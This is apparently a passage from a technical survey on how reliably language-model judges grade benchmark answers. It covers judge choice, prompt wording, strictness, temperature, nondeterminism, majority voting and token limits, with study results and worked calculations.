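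All four datasets are text-only. In three of them, the judge picks the better of two responses. Only the fourth, Judge's Verdict, resembles the grading of benchmark answers, because the judge gives a single answer one of three grades. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels.

| Dataset | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
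| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A larger judge helped on LLMBar, whose examples are designed to mislead judges, and on Chatbot Arena, but not on the other two datasets. The drop on Judge's Verdict is within the margin of error for 200 items. Of 18 comparisons between neighboring sizes or releases, only two showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in the pairwise tests.

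Larger upgrades can still improve a judge. Norman and colleagues found large gains on JudgeBench between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, whereas the MiniMax releases were small updates to one model. The gap between Qwen3-32B and GLM-5.1 on LLMBar also shows that the choice of model family can matter more than an upgrade within a family. But no judge was best on all four datasets, so results on one kind of material are a poor guide to which judge to use on another.

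Irrelevant features swayed more accurate judges less often, but still affected them. On LLMBar, adding harmless filler text swayed Qwen3-1.7B in 55% of cases and the MiniMax models in about 13%. This also matters for grading against a reference, because tested models differ in how much they write. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's. This weakness doesn't directly apply to grading a single answer, because there is no second response to swap.

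Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote is a poor substitute for using a better judge. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting helps little here because the same judge mostly repeats its mistakes. Combining different judges also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

Two judges with the same accuracy can give a tested model different scores. The statistical test that Yang and colleagues used checks whether one judge is right more often than the other, not how many verdicts differ. If a new version of a judge corrects 50 of the old version's mistakes but makes 50 new ones, its accuracy stays the same even though 100 verdicts change. These changes may affect one tested model's score much more than another's, as happened with the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Benchmark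 makers can check for this before switching judges by grading the same saved answers with both and comparing the verdicts for each tested model.

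## How the wording of the judging prompt changes verdicts

A judge's verdicts also depend on the judging prompt. Some changes only reword the request, such as replacing "Is this correct?" with "Is this accurate?" Others change the task itself by setting a stricter standard or giving the judge more information. An ideal judge would give the same verdicts after a rewording, but a new standard should change some of them.

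It can be hard to tell whether a change to a judging prompt only rewords the standard or sets a new one. For example, the Video-ChatGPT prompt counts paraphrases as matches, and people could disagree about whether "accept equivalent answers" would mean the same thing.

### Rewording the same request

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 text-only items, using two instructions per item that request the same decision in different words. The task most like answer grading has 250 statements, half of them true, and the judge decides whether each is factually correct. One pair of instructions reads:

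- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

A judge can also disagree with itself when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. To avoid blaming the wording for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent every prompt twice and calculated

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

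The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that get the same verdict in two runs of the judge. JSS_para compares runs that use two different wordings of the prompt, and JSS_rep compares repeated runs of each wording. If JSS_para minus JSS_rep is −0.05, rewording changed about five more verdicts per hundred than repetition did.

The table shows results for the true-or-false statements, in percent and percentage points.

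| Judge | Same verdict, same wording | Same verdict, new wording | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.2 | 98.0 | −1.2 (−3.2 to 0.4) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 97.6 | −1.6 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.8 | 88.8 | −2.0 (−5.6 to 1.6) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 95.6 | −4.4 (−7.2 to −2.0) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 94.8 | −4.4 (−7.2 to −1.8) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100.0 | 90.8 | −9.2 (−12.8 to −5.6) |
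| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8 | 88.4 | −11.4 (−15.6 to −7.4) |
| Magistral Small | 94.4 | 80.4 | −14.0 (−19.0 to −9.4) |

The interval excludes zero for 21 of the 25 judges. The 24 judges that agreed with themselves at least 90% of the time lost an average of 5.7 points. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so their results aren't fully independent evidence. Allowing for this, the published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 8.5 points. Size did not reliably predict stability within the Qwen3 family, where the 8B, 14B and 32B models lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points. The study included no OpenAI judges.

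DeepSeek's small loss is hard to interpret because the judge was already unstable. Suppose a judge says yes to an item with probability p under one wording and q under the other. For yes-or-no verdicts, the expected value of ΔJSS on that item works out to

$$-(p - q)^2$$

A judge that switches from always answering yes to always answering no loses the full 1. One that goes from answering yes 90% of the time to 60% loses only 0.09, although the wording has clearly affected it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for judges whose own verdicts agree less than 90% of the time, and a small loss for a judge just above that threshold also deserves some caution.

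The score also doesn't measure whether verdicts are correct or which way they change. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdicts each time it saw the same prompt, but its verdicts on 11 of the 250 statements changed when the prompt was reworded. The share of accepted statements would rise by 4.4 percentage points if all 11 changed from no to yes, but would barely move if the changes split about evenly between the two directions.

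The main limitation for benchmark grading is that the judge gets no reference answer. Each prompt contains only the instruction and the statement, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Comparing two short answers is usually easier, and rewording the prompt may matter less when a reference makes the verdict clear. It could still matter for borderline answers, where the verdict depends on how the judge interprets "matches". The 5.7-point figure is a reason to test a judging prompt, but not an estimate of the error on a multimodal benchmark.

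Rewording the prompt affected ratings much more than yes-or-no verdicts. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, the average loss was 18.1 points. Most of the extra loss came from having five possible answers, since a judge close to choosing either 3 or 4 can easily switch between them. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points, not far above the 5.7 for factual statements. Benchmarks that turn a rating into a verdict, such as the Video Thinking Test with its cut-off above 3, are probably still sensitive to wording for answers near the cut-off.

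These findings assume that the paired instructions are equivalent, which Bellibatlu and colleagues checked with a program but not with independent readers. In an earlier version of their benchmark, one instruction was to say whether a response contained factual errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant for the other instructions. A judge that answered both versions correctly looked inconsistent. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark. This is reassuring about the current results, but the mistake suggests that benchmark makers should read their own paraphrases carefully.

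### The argument that judges reduce prompt sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that using a language model as a judge makes evaluation less sensitive to prompt wording. They asked seven language models the same text-only questions using 12 differently worded prompts. They then compared rigid scoring methods with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that saw the reference answer.

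On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the rigid method picked the option the model assigned the highest probability. Gemma-2's accuracy then ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. The paper gives the judge's range as 17 points, but 12 results that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so 1.7 seems more likely.

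The judge also made model rankings more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between prompts, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every prompt. The first two rows cover four open models, the third covers four models that could process long texts, and the last covers all seven.

| Questions | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
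| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the rigid method used a program that recognizes equivalent formulas and was as stable as the judge. Much of the instability elsewhere therefore seems to come from poor scoring programs, and a careful program can fix it where answers have a standard form.

Human graders confirmed that the tested models' answers were fairly stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade the models' answers under all 12 prompts to 50 questions from each of six datasets. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond the figure was only 52%, so some of the variation there came from real differences in correctness, which even a perfect judge would report.

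These results don't contradict JudgeSense, because the 12 prompts went to the tested models while the judging prompt stayed the same within each benchmark, as Bellibatlu and colleagues themselves point out. A judge can recognize a right answer in many formats and still be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions.

The judge still looks like a better choice than a crude scoring rule. If rewording the prompt changes five verdicts in a hundred, the benchmark score can move by at most five points, far less than Gemma-2's 65-point range under rigid scoring. But the comparison is rough because JudgeSense supplied no reference answers and the two studies used different questions.

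### Adding examples, reasons and other information

The best multimodal evidence on prompt content comes from Mañas and colleagues, who removed or added one part of their judging prompt at a time. Flan-T5 judged answers to about 4,000 visual questions that they had set aside for developing the prompt. Their usual prompt included eight graded examples, asked the judge to give reasons before its rating, and left out rare reference answers. The figures are correlations with human grades, multiplied by 100.

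| Judging prompt | BLIP-2, VQAv2 | BLIP, VQAv2 | BLIP-2, VG-QA | BLIP, VG-QA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt, eight examples | 67.5 | 74.8 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| Four examples | 68.9 | 73.4 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| One example | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| No reasons | 58.7 | 68.0 | 63.9 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| Rare references kept | 62.5 | 74.1 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Image caption added | 68.5 | 71.3 | 63.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

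Going from one example to four helped far more than going from four to eight. The examples probably help partly by showing the judge how strict to be. In one, the answer "fruit" gets the lowest rating because the question asks what type of fruit is in the picture. In another, "horse" gets the highest rating when the reference is "horse statue". A general instruction to judge correctness would not settle how to rate either answer.

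Asking the judge for reasons raised the correlation by 7 to 9 points on VQAv2 but lowered it by about 2 on VG-QA. Mañas and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when the judge has to reconcile ten reference answers that may disagree, as on VQAv2, and adds little when there is only one, as on VG-QA. The overall correlation rose by just 1.2 points, which hides most of the effect.

Removing rare reference answers helped on VQAv2 and could not affect results on VG-QA. Adding a human-written image caption slightly improved three of the four results but lowered the other by 3.5 points. Mañas and colleagues left captions out of their final prompt because the gain was small and users without existing captions would need another model to write them.

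Mañas and colleagues developed the prompt on the same answers they used for these comparisons, so it may look slightly better here than it would on new ones. They also report no margins of error. They tuned the prompt for Flan-T5 and used it unchanged with GPT-3.5, so a different prompt might have worked better for GPT-3.5.

Extra guidance in the judging prompt appears to help larger models more than small ones. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, tried five types of judging prompt with 37 models. Detailed criteria and worked reasoning improved the verdicts of most larger models, especially those with at least 32 billion parameters, but most small models did no better with them than with a basic prompt. Verdicts were slightly worse on average when the prompt asked for them before the explanation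 rather than after it. The study used only text, most of its 534 items concern harmful content, and only 68 test factual correctness against a reference.

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, found a larger effect from the layout of the prompt. Their judges graded plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools, which is a text-only task. The researchers scored the judges' agreement with a rule-based program, where 100 is a perfect match. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, agreement was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher when the prompt requested a separate rating for each of four criteria than when it was free-form. With another judge and another tested model, the advantage was 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, and the free-form prompt did slightly better on hard ones. One successful test is therefore not enough to justify adopting a prompt layout.

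Verma and colleagues also compared grading with and without a reference plan. The reference helped some judges, but on average it made Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings 3.9 points less accurate and GPT-5.4's 1.5 points less accurate. The researchers attribute this to the judges penalizing workable plans that ordered the steps differently from the reference. A reference answer could cause a similar problem for visual questions with several valid answers.

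A further test, in which the judges received a reference plan from a different task, makes this explanation less certain. On one model's plans for hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.9 with the wrong reference, 78.9 with the right one and 84.6 with none. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemini relies too heavily on the reference. But a judge that closely followed a reference from another task should have rejected nearly every plan. Gemini may instead have graded more strictly whenever the prompt contained a reference. Either way, adding information to a prompt can change the standard a judge applies, even if the instructions about strictness stay the same.

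### Strict and lenient standards

Mañas and colleagues include a borderline answer among the graded examples in their prompt. The question is "What are the people in the picture doing?", the reference answers are all "sitting", and the candidate answer is "they are resting". This is borderline because people who are sitting are often, but not always, resting.

The right verdict is no under a strict standard, which requires the answer to state the same fact as the reference, but yes under a lenient one, which only requires the answer to be consistent with the reference. Mañas and colleagues gave the answer half credit.

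A few borderline answers can change which model ranks first. Suppose that out of 100 answers, model A gives 72 that are clearly right, 2 borderline and 26 wrong, while model B gives 68, 12 and 20. Model A leads 72 to 68 if the prompt tells the judge to reject borderline answers, but model B leads 80 to 74 if the prompt tells it to accept them.

| | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
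| Model A | 72 | 73 | 74 |
| Model B | 68 | 74 | 80 |

The judge follows its instructions perfectly in all three columns. Comparing its verdicts with human verdicts would be misleading unless the people applied the same standard. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) addressed this by basing their judging prompts on the guidelines they gave their human graders. They used short trivia questions with reference answers, on which individual graders agreed with the three-person majority 98.5% of the time.

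Even in this simple setting, the best judges' scores for some tested models differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. Thakur and colleagues report that judges were sensitive to the length and quality of the prompt and tended to be lenient, particularly with answers that were too vague. The judges that agreed best with people, however, rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones.

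Laddha and colleagues tested strict and lenient instructions directly. They gave small judges one of six personas (short descriptions of how to behave) and had them grade text-only answers against references. The lenient persona told the judge to forgive errors and give partial credit. The table shows accuracy in percent for four judges, with either a one-word verdict or a verdict after written reasoning.

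| Judge | Reply | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One word | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 83.7 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| Phi-4 | One word | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Phi-4 | Reasoning | 87.2 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

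The six personas barely changed the accuracy of the two strongest judges. With one-word verdicts, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by 0.08 points across the personas and Phi-4's by 0.55. Each setting had 64,824 verdicts, so chance can't have hidden a large effect on accuracy. This is good evidence that a capable judge can follow a clear reference answer despite instructions that push it toward leniency or strictness.

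The weaker judges were much less stable. Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.2 points with the lenient persona when it gave a one-word verdict, and Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 points with the strict persona when it reasoned first. Reasoning probably gave Phi-4-mini more chances to reverse a correct verdict, but it reduced Llama's loss from the lenient persona.

Changing the prompt, like changing the judge, can shift a benchmark score even when the judging accuracy stays the same. If a tested model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, a judge with r = 5% and f = 10% makes 70 mistakes and accepts 610 answers. If a lenient instruction changes the rates to r = 3% and f = 13%, the judge still makes 70 mistakes but accepts 634 answers. Its accuracy remains 93%, while the tested model's score rises from 61.0% to 63.4%. The accuracy figures for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 therefore do not show whether their personas shifted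 some verdicts in opposite directions.

A lenient prompt also distorts the ratings of weak models more than those of strong ones. In the study by Verma and colleagues, the prompt for judges without a reference plan made full marks the default rating. Changing the default to half marks brought ratings on hard tasks closer to those of the rule-based program. The improvement was 5.6 points for the weakest tested model and 4.1 for the next weakest, but at most 1 point for the three strongest. Weak models give more wrong answers for a lenient judge to accept, so a generous default makes them look closer to strong models than they are.

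There seem to be no comparable tests of strict and lenient prompts on multimodal answers. Mañas and colleagues came closest when they added a warning for yes/no questions, which made the standard stricter but helped GPT-3.5 only slightly. Such instructions may well matter more for visual questions than for the questions Laddha and colleagues used, most of which have a definite number or option as the answer. Many visual questions have several valid answers or allow different amounts of detail, so the verdict depends on how much the judge lets an answer differ from the reference.

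## Temperature and repeated grading

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer even when the prompt doesn't change. One cause is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. The Video-ChatGPT script leaves it at OpenAI's default of 1. Researchers who want repeatable grades usually set it to 0.

### What temperature does to a verdict

Before writing a token, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next. The temperature T determines how those scores become probabilities:

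$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i. For a judge that replies only "yes" or "no", this simplifies to

$$\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{no}}} = e^{(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})/T}$$

If the judge outputs "yes" for a given answer 60% of the time at temperature 1, the odds of a "yes" are 1.5 to 1, and halving the temperature squares them to 2.25 to 1.

| Temperature | Chance of "yes" |
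|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0 | 100% |

At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply picks the token with the highest score.

At temperature 0 the judge's verdict is fixed, but it is no better founded. Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 60% on each of 100 answers, 50 of which are right. At temperature 1 it accepts about 30 of the right answers and rejects about 20 of the wrong ones, so about 50 verdicts are correct. At temperature 0 it accepts all 100, and 50 verdicts are still correct. Temperature 0 would give more correct verdicts than temperature 1 if 60 of the answers were right (60 against about 52), and fewer if 40 were right (40 against about 48). In all three cases, a "yes" is as likely to be right at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

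### Grading one benchmark twice

Suppose a judge grades a benchmark's 1,000 answers twice. Its verdict is fixed for 900 of them and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" for each of the other 100. Each of those 100 verdicts has a 50% chance of changing between runs, so the two runs differ on about 50 answers, or 5%.

The accuracy that the benchmark reports changes much less, because most changes from "yes" to "no" cancel out against changes the other way. The number of "yes" verdicts among the 100 has a standard deviation of

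$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$$

which is 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on 1,000 answers. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are stable.

Temperature 0 removes this random variation but can shift the score by much more than the variation did. If the judge gave "yes" a 51% probability on each of the 100 uncertain answers, it would accept about 51 of them at temperature 1 and all 100 at temperature 0. Reported accuracy would rise by 4.9 points. Scores from the two settings therefore aren't safely comparable, even with the same judge and prompt.

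### How often verdicts change

The best-known measurement of this kind, in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), concerns pairwise judging without a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini chose the better of two text responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of trials that differ from the most common outcome.

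Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 1, the median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so typical comparisons would probably be steadier.

Some of the remaining flips may come from the order of the two responses, which Yagubyan shuffled between trials, rather than from randomness in the judge. A deterministic judge that always picked the first response would have a flip rate near 50%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini reached 50% on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the way OpenAI runs its models, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of order.

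Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different things. For example, if a judge accepts an answer 95% of the time, its flip rate is 5% by Yagubyan's definition, but two runs disagree 9.5% of the time, and five runs include at least one disagreement 23% of the time.

### Repeatability when there is a reference answer

The test closest to ordinary answer grading is in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek-V3.2 graded 1,151 short answers to school and university physics questions against a model solution. The task was text-only, and the judge gave a whole number of marks rather than a yes or no, though most questions were worth only one or two marks.

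At temperature 0, 93.4% of the answers received the same mark in all five runs. If the remaining 6.6% each received two different marks, any two runs would differ on roughly 3% to 4% of answers. Raising the temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference. Between 91% and 97% of marks were still identical across five runs, depending on the setting and on whether the judge had a solution. Most of these verdicts were presumably too clear for moderate randomness to change.

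Repeated grading was less consistent for long answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 graded sets of five physics essays at temperature 0, none of the 60 sets received the same total in all six runs, and individual totals varied by up to 15 marks out of 100.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to do research, includes a small text-only test with short factual answers. GPT-4.1 graded the same 300 answers twice and gave scores of 67.67% and 66.33%. The net difference is four verdicts, though more may have changed and cancelled out. Rerunning the tested model had a much larger effect, changing its final answers in 29.3% of cases. For a benchmark maker with a fixed budget, rerunning the tested model may be more useful than repeating the grading.

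*Text2Vis* (2025), a benchmark in which models produce charts from text, is one of two studies that tested repeatability on multimodal tasks. GPT-4o graded the same 236 samples five times. The average for "Answer Match" did not change, and 97.5% of samples kept the same overall pass or fail result. The paper reports that the sampling settings were identical in each run but doesn't specify them.

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested a harder task, in which a model read 435 handwritten geometry exams and gave a yes-or-no verdict on 28 criteria for each. When it graded the same exam twice, the total out of 40 was identical in 67.5% of cases. Because each total combines many verdicts, this rate can be much lower than the other results even if individual verdicts rarely change. If the criteria varied independently and changes never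 cancelled out, a 1.4% chance of change per criterion would produce this figure. Small instabilities add up in the same way in the Video Thinking Test's robustness score.

### Why temperature 0 can still vary

A model at temperature 0 always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical prompts should produce identical replies, but on hosted models they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests.

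Computers store most of the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In one of the article's examples, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores at different times. This rarely matters when one token is far ahead, but it can change which token scores highest when two are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

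Thinking Machines Lab argues that the common explanation for the variation, parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for deployed language models. Repeating the same multiplication on the same batch always gives exactly the same result. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation, because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the arithmetic behind their scores (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

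To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". A judge that returns one word has far fewer places to diverge than one that writes out its reasoning first, but a near-tie between "yes" and "no" can still change the verdict.

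With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software is slower, and in a test with a smaller model it took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that common serving programs have begun to offer this option, so researchers who run a downloadable judge themselves can use it. Anyone using a hosted judge depends on the provider to offer it. The fixed order doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of graphics processor, which matters when another laboratory tries to reproduce a score.

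### Temperature has little effect on accuracy

Several text-only studies found that temperature hardly affects grading accuracy, which is separate from repeatability. In the physics study, grading with a model solution gave an average error of 11.0% to 11.2% of the available marks at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

Verma and colleagues found the same for judges that rated AI agents' plans 0, 0.5 or 1. Qwen3-32B's agreement with the rule-based program varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. A second judge graded another model's plans, and its agreement varied by at most 0.25 points. They did not test temperature 0. They averaged agreement over thousands of plans, so individual ratings could have changed much more.

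A stable correlation can hide changes in how consistently a judge scores. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored how strongly responses flattered the user. Across three temperatures, the variance of repeated scores for the same response grew about tenfold, while the correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended level of flattery stayed near 0.88.

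Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested temperature together with repeated grading. Their judge scored four responses to a question from 1 to 10, and its choice was correct only if the best response had the highest score outright. The benchmark, RewardBench 2, covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other qualities in text. With one call per response, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% at every temperature. Averaging eight calls helped at every temperature, but most at the highest. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

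| Temperature | One call | Eight calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 77.1% | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 9.8 points |

Eight calls at temperature 0 mostly repeat the same score, so averaging them adds little. At temperature 1, scores of 7, 8, 8 and 7 are more informative than a single 8 because they show that the judge's ratings are split between 7 and 8.

Much of the gain at temperature 1 seems to come from breaking ties, which Lail and Markham count as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions with one call to 4.5% with eight. Among questions without a tie, the judge was right about 90% of the time with one call and 85% with eight. If the ties were for first place, choosing randomly among the tied responses might have added up to 10 points without extra calls. A yes-or-no verdict on a single answer can't tie, so grading each answer eight times is unlikely to give benchmark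 makers a gain of this size.

### Repeatable and wrong

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that judges' repeatability can differ greatly from their accuracy. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each, at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Scoring essays is much more open-ended than checking an answer against a reference.

The judges mostly repeated their own scores. For nine of the twelve, a single score was reliable enough to pass a common threshold for consistency (0.80, where 1 is perfect), and the other three needed two scores. But the judges differed widely in how strict they were. On the same essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved a judge's average by no more than 9 points.

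Repeated grading can't remove a judge's consistent bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, averaged over three runs, had a typical error of 243 points. Averaging an unlimited number of further runs would lower this only to about 242, assuming its scores varied between runs as much as the average judge's did. Removing its 189-point bias would lower it to about 153. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and they also contain errors. But two of the judges differ by 219 points, a gap that doesn't depend on the human scores, so at least one of them must be far off.

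The physics study found a similar failure in a setting closer to benchmark grading. When Yeadon and colleagues replaced the model solution with a false one, DeepSeek-V3.2's average error rose from about 11% of the available marks to about 36%. Yet 89.5% of the marks were identical in all five runs at temperature 0. A wrong reference answer can therefore produce wrong verdicts that look reliable because they are repeated across runs.

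Norman and colleagues also found consistent but biased verdicts in pairwise judging. At temperature 0, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, but they strongly favored responses because of their position.

### When a majority vote helps

Majority voting means grading the same answer several times and keeping the most common verdict. If each vote is right with probability p, and the votes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

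$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Taking the majority of three grades helps when the judge usually grades an answer correctly and hurts when it usually grades it incorrectly. Voting raises the judge's accuracy on an answer from 80% to about 90%, for example, but lowers it from 40% to 35%. It has no effect when the accuracy is exactly 50%.

When a judge returns a single word, voting at temperature 1 mostly uses many calls to approximate the result of one call at temperature 0. As the number of votes grows, the majority converges on the more probable word, which is also the word returned at temperature 0. Voting is more useful when the judge reasons before its verdict, because different runs can follow different lines of reasoning, whereas temperature 0 produces only one.

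Yagubyan calculated how many votes a judge needs for a stable verdict. A single vote at temperature 1 matched the majority of 50 votes 86.6% of the time on average. Reaching 90% agreement took 3 votes, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes. These figures come from the pairwise task with closely matched responses, and they measure agreement with the judge's own long-run preference, not whether that preference is right.

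Votes from the same judge are far from independent. A common formula converts K votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K - 1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between the votes' errors. In the pairwise tests by Yang and colleagues, where voting barely improved accuracy, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. Five votes were worth about 1.05 independent ones at most. For the MiniMax judges, with ρ around 0.7, they were worth about 1.3.

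Using different judges helps more, but they also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten downloadable judges choosing between pairs of responses were equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18, though on a text classification task rather than answer grading. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so no voting rule could have corrected those errors. If the judges' errors had been independent, there would have been almost no such items.

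When judges grade against the same faulty reference, they can all make the same mistake. Yeadon and colleagues tested five models from different companies with false reference solutions, and in the worst cases all five gave zero marks to a fully correct answer. Benchmark makers may be less likely to check answers where the reference is wrong if the judges' vote is unanimous.

Disagreement between grades can be more useful than the majority verdict, because it shows people which answers to check. On the short physics questions, the spread between the five models' marks correlated strongly (0.85) with the size of their combined error. The 20% of answers with the widest spread accounted for 59% of the total error. On essays, where no single answer is correct, the spread did not predict the errors.

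Disagreement between repeated calls to one judge seems to be a much weaker signal. Lail and Markham tried using the variation in a judge's own scores to identify its wrong choices, and this scored only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, for short answers with clear references, one call each to two or three different judges looks like a better use of money than many calls to the same one.

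## Token limits and reading the verdict

The token limit sets how many tokens a judge may write in its reply. When the judge reaches the limit, the software stops it, even in the middle of a sentence. The judge usually has no information about the limit, so it doesn't shorten its reasoning to fit. What gets lost depends on the order in which the judge writes things:

| The judge writes | What a low limit removes | Likely result |
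|---|---|---|
| One word | Usually nothing | A readable verdict |
| The verdict, then its reasons | The end of the reasons | A readable verdict that is harder to check |
| Its reasons, then the verdict | The verdict | No verdict, or a misread one |
| A dictionary with labelled fields | The last field or the closing bracket | The program may reject the whole reply |

The Video-ChatGPT judge returns a short dictionary containing a yes or no and a score. If the token limit cuts off the output just after "yes", a person can still read the verdict, but a program that expects a complete dictionary reports an error.

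A cut-off reply is easy to detect because model providers usually send a "finish reason" with each reply. Arize's *How do I resolve Phoenix evals showing not parsable*, a help page for an evaluation tool, recommends checking whether the finish reason is "length", which means the reply hit the token limit, and raising the limit if so. If the reply ended normally, the judge probably used the wrong format, and a higher limit won't help.

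### Ten tokens or 8,192

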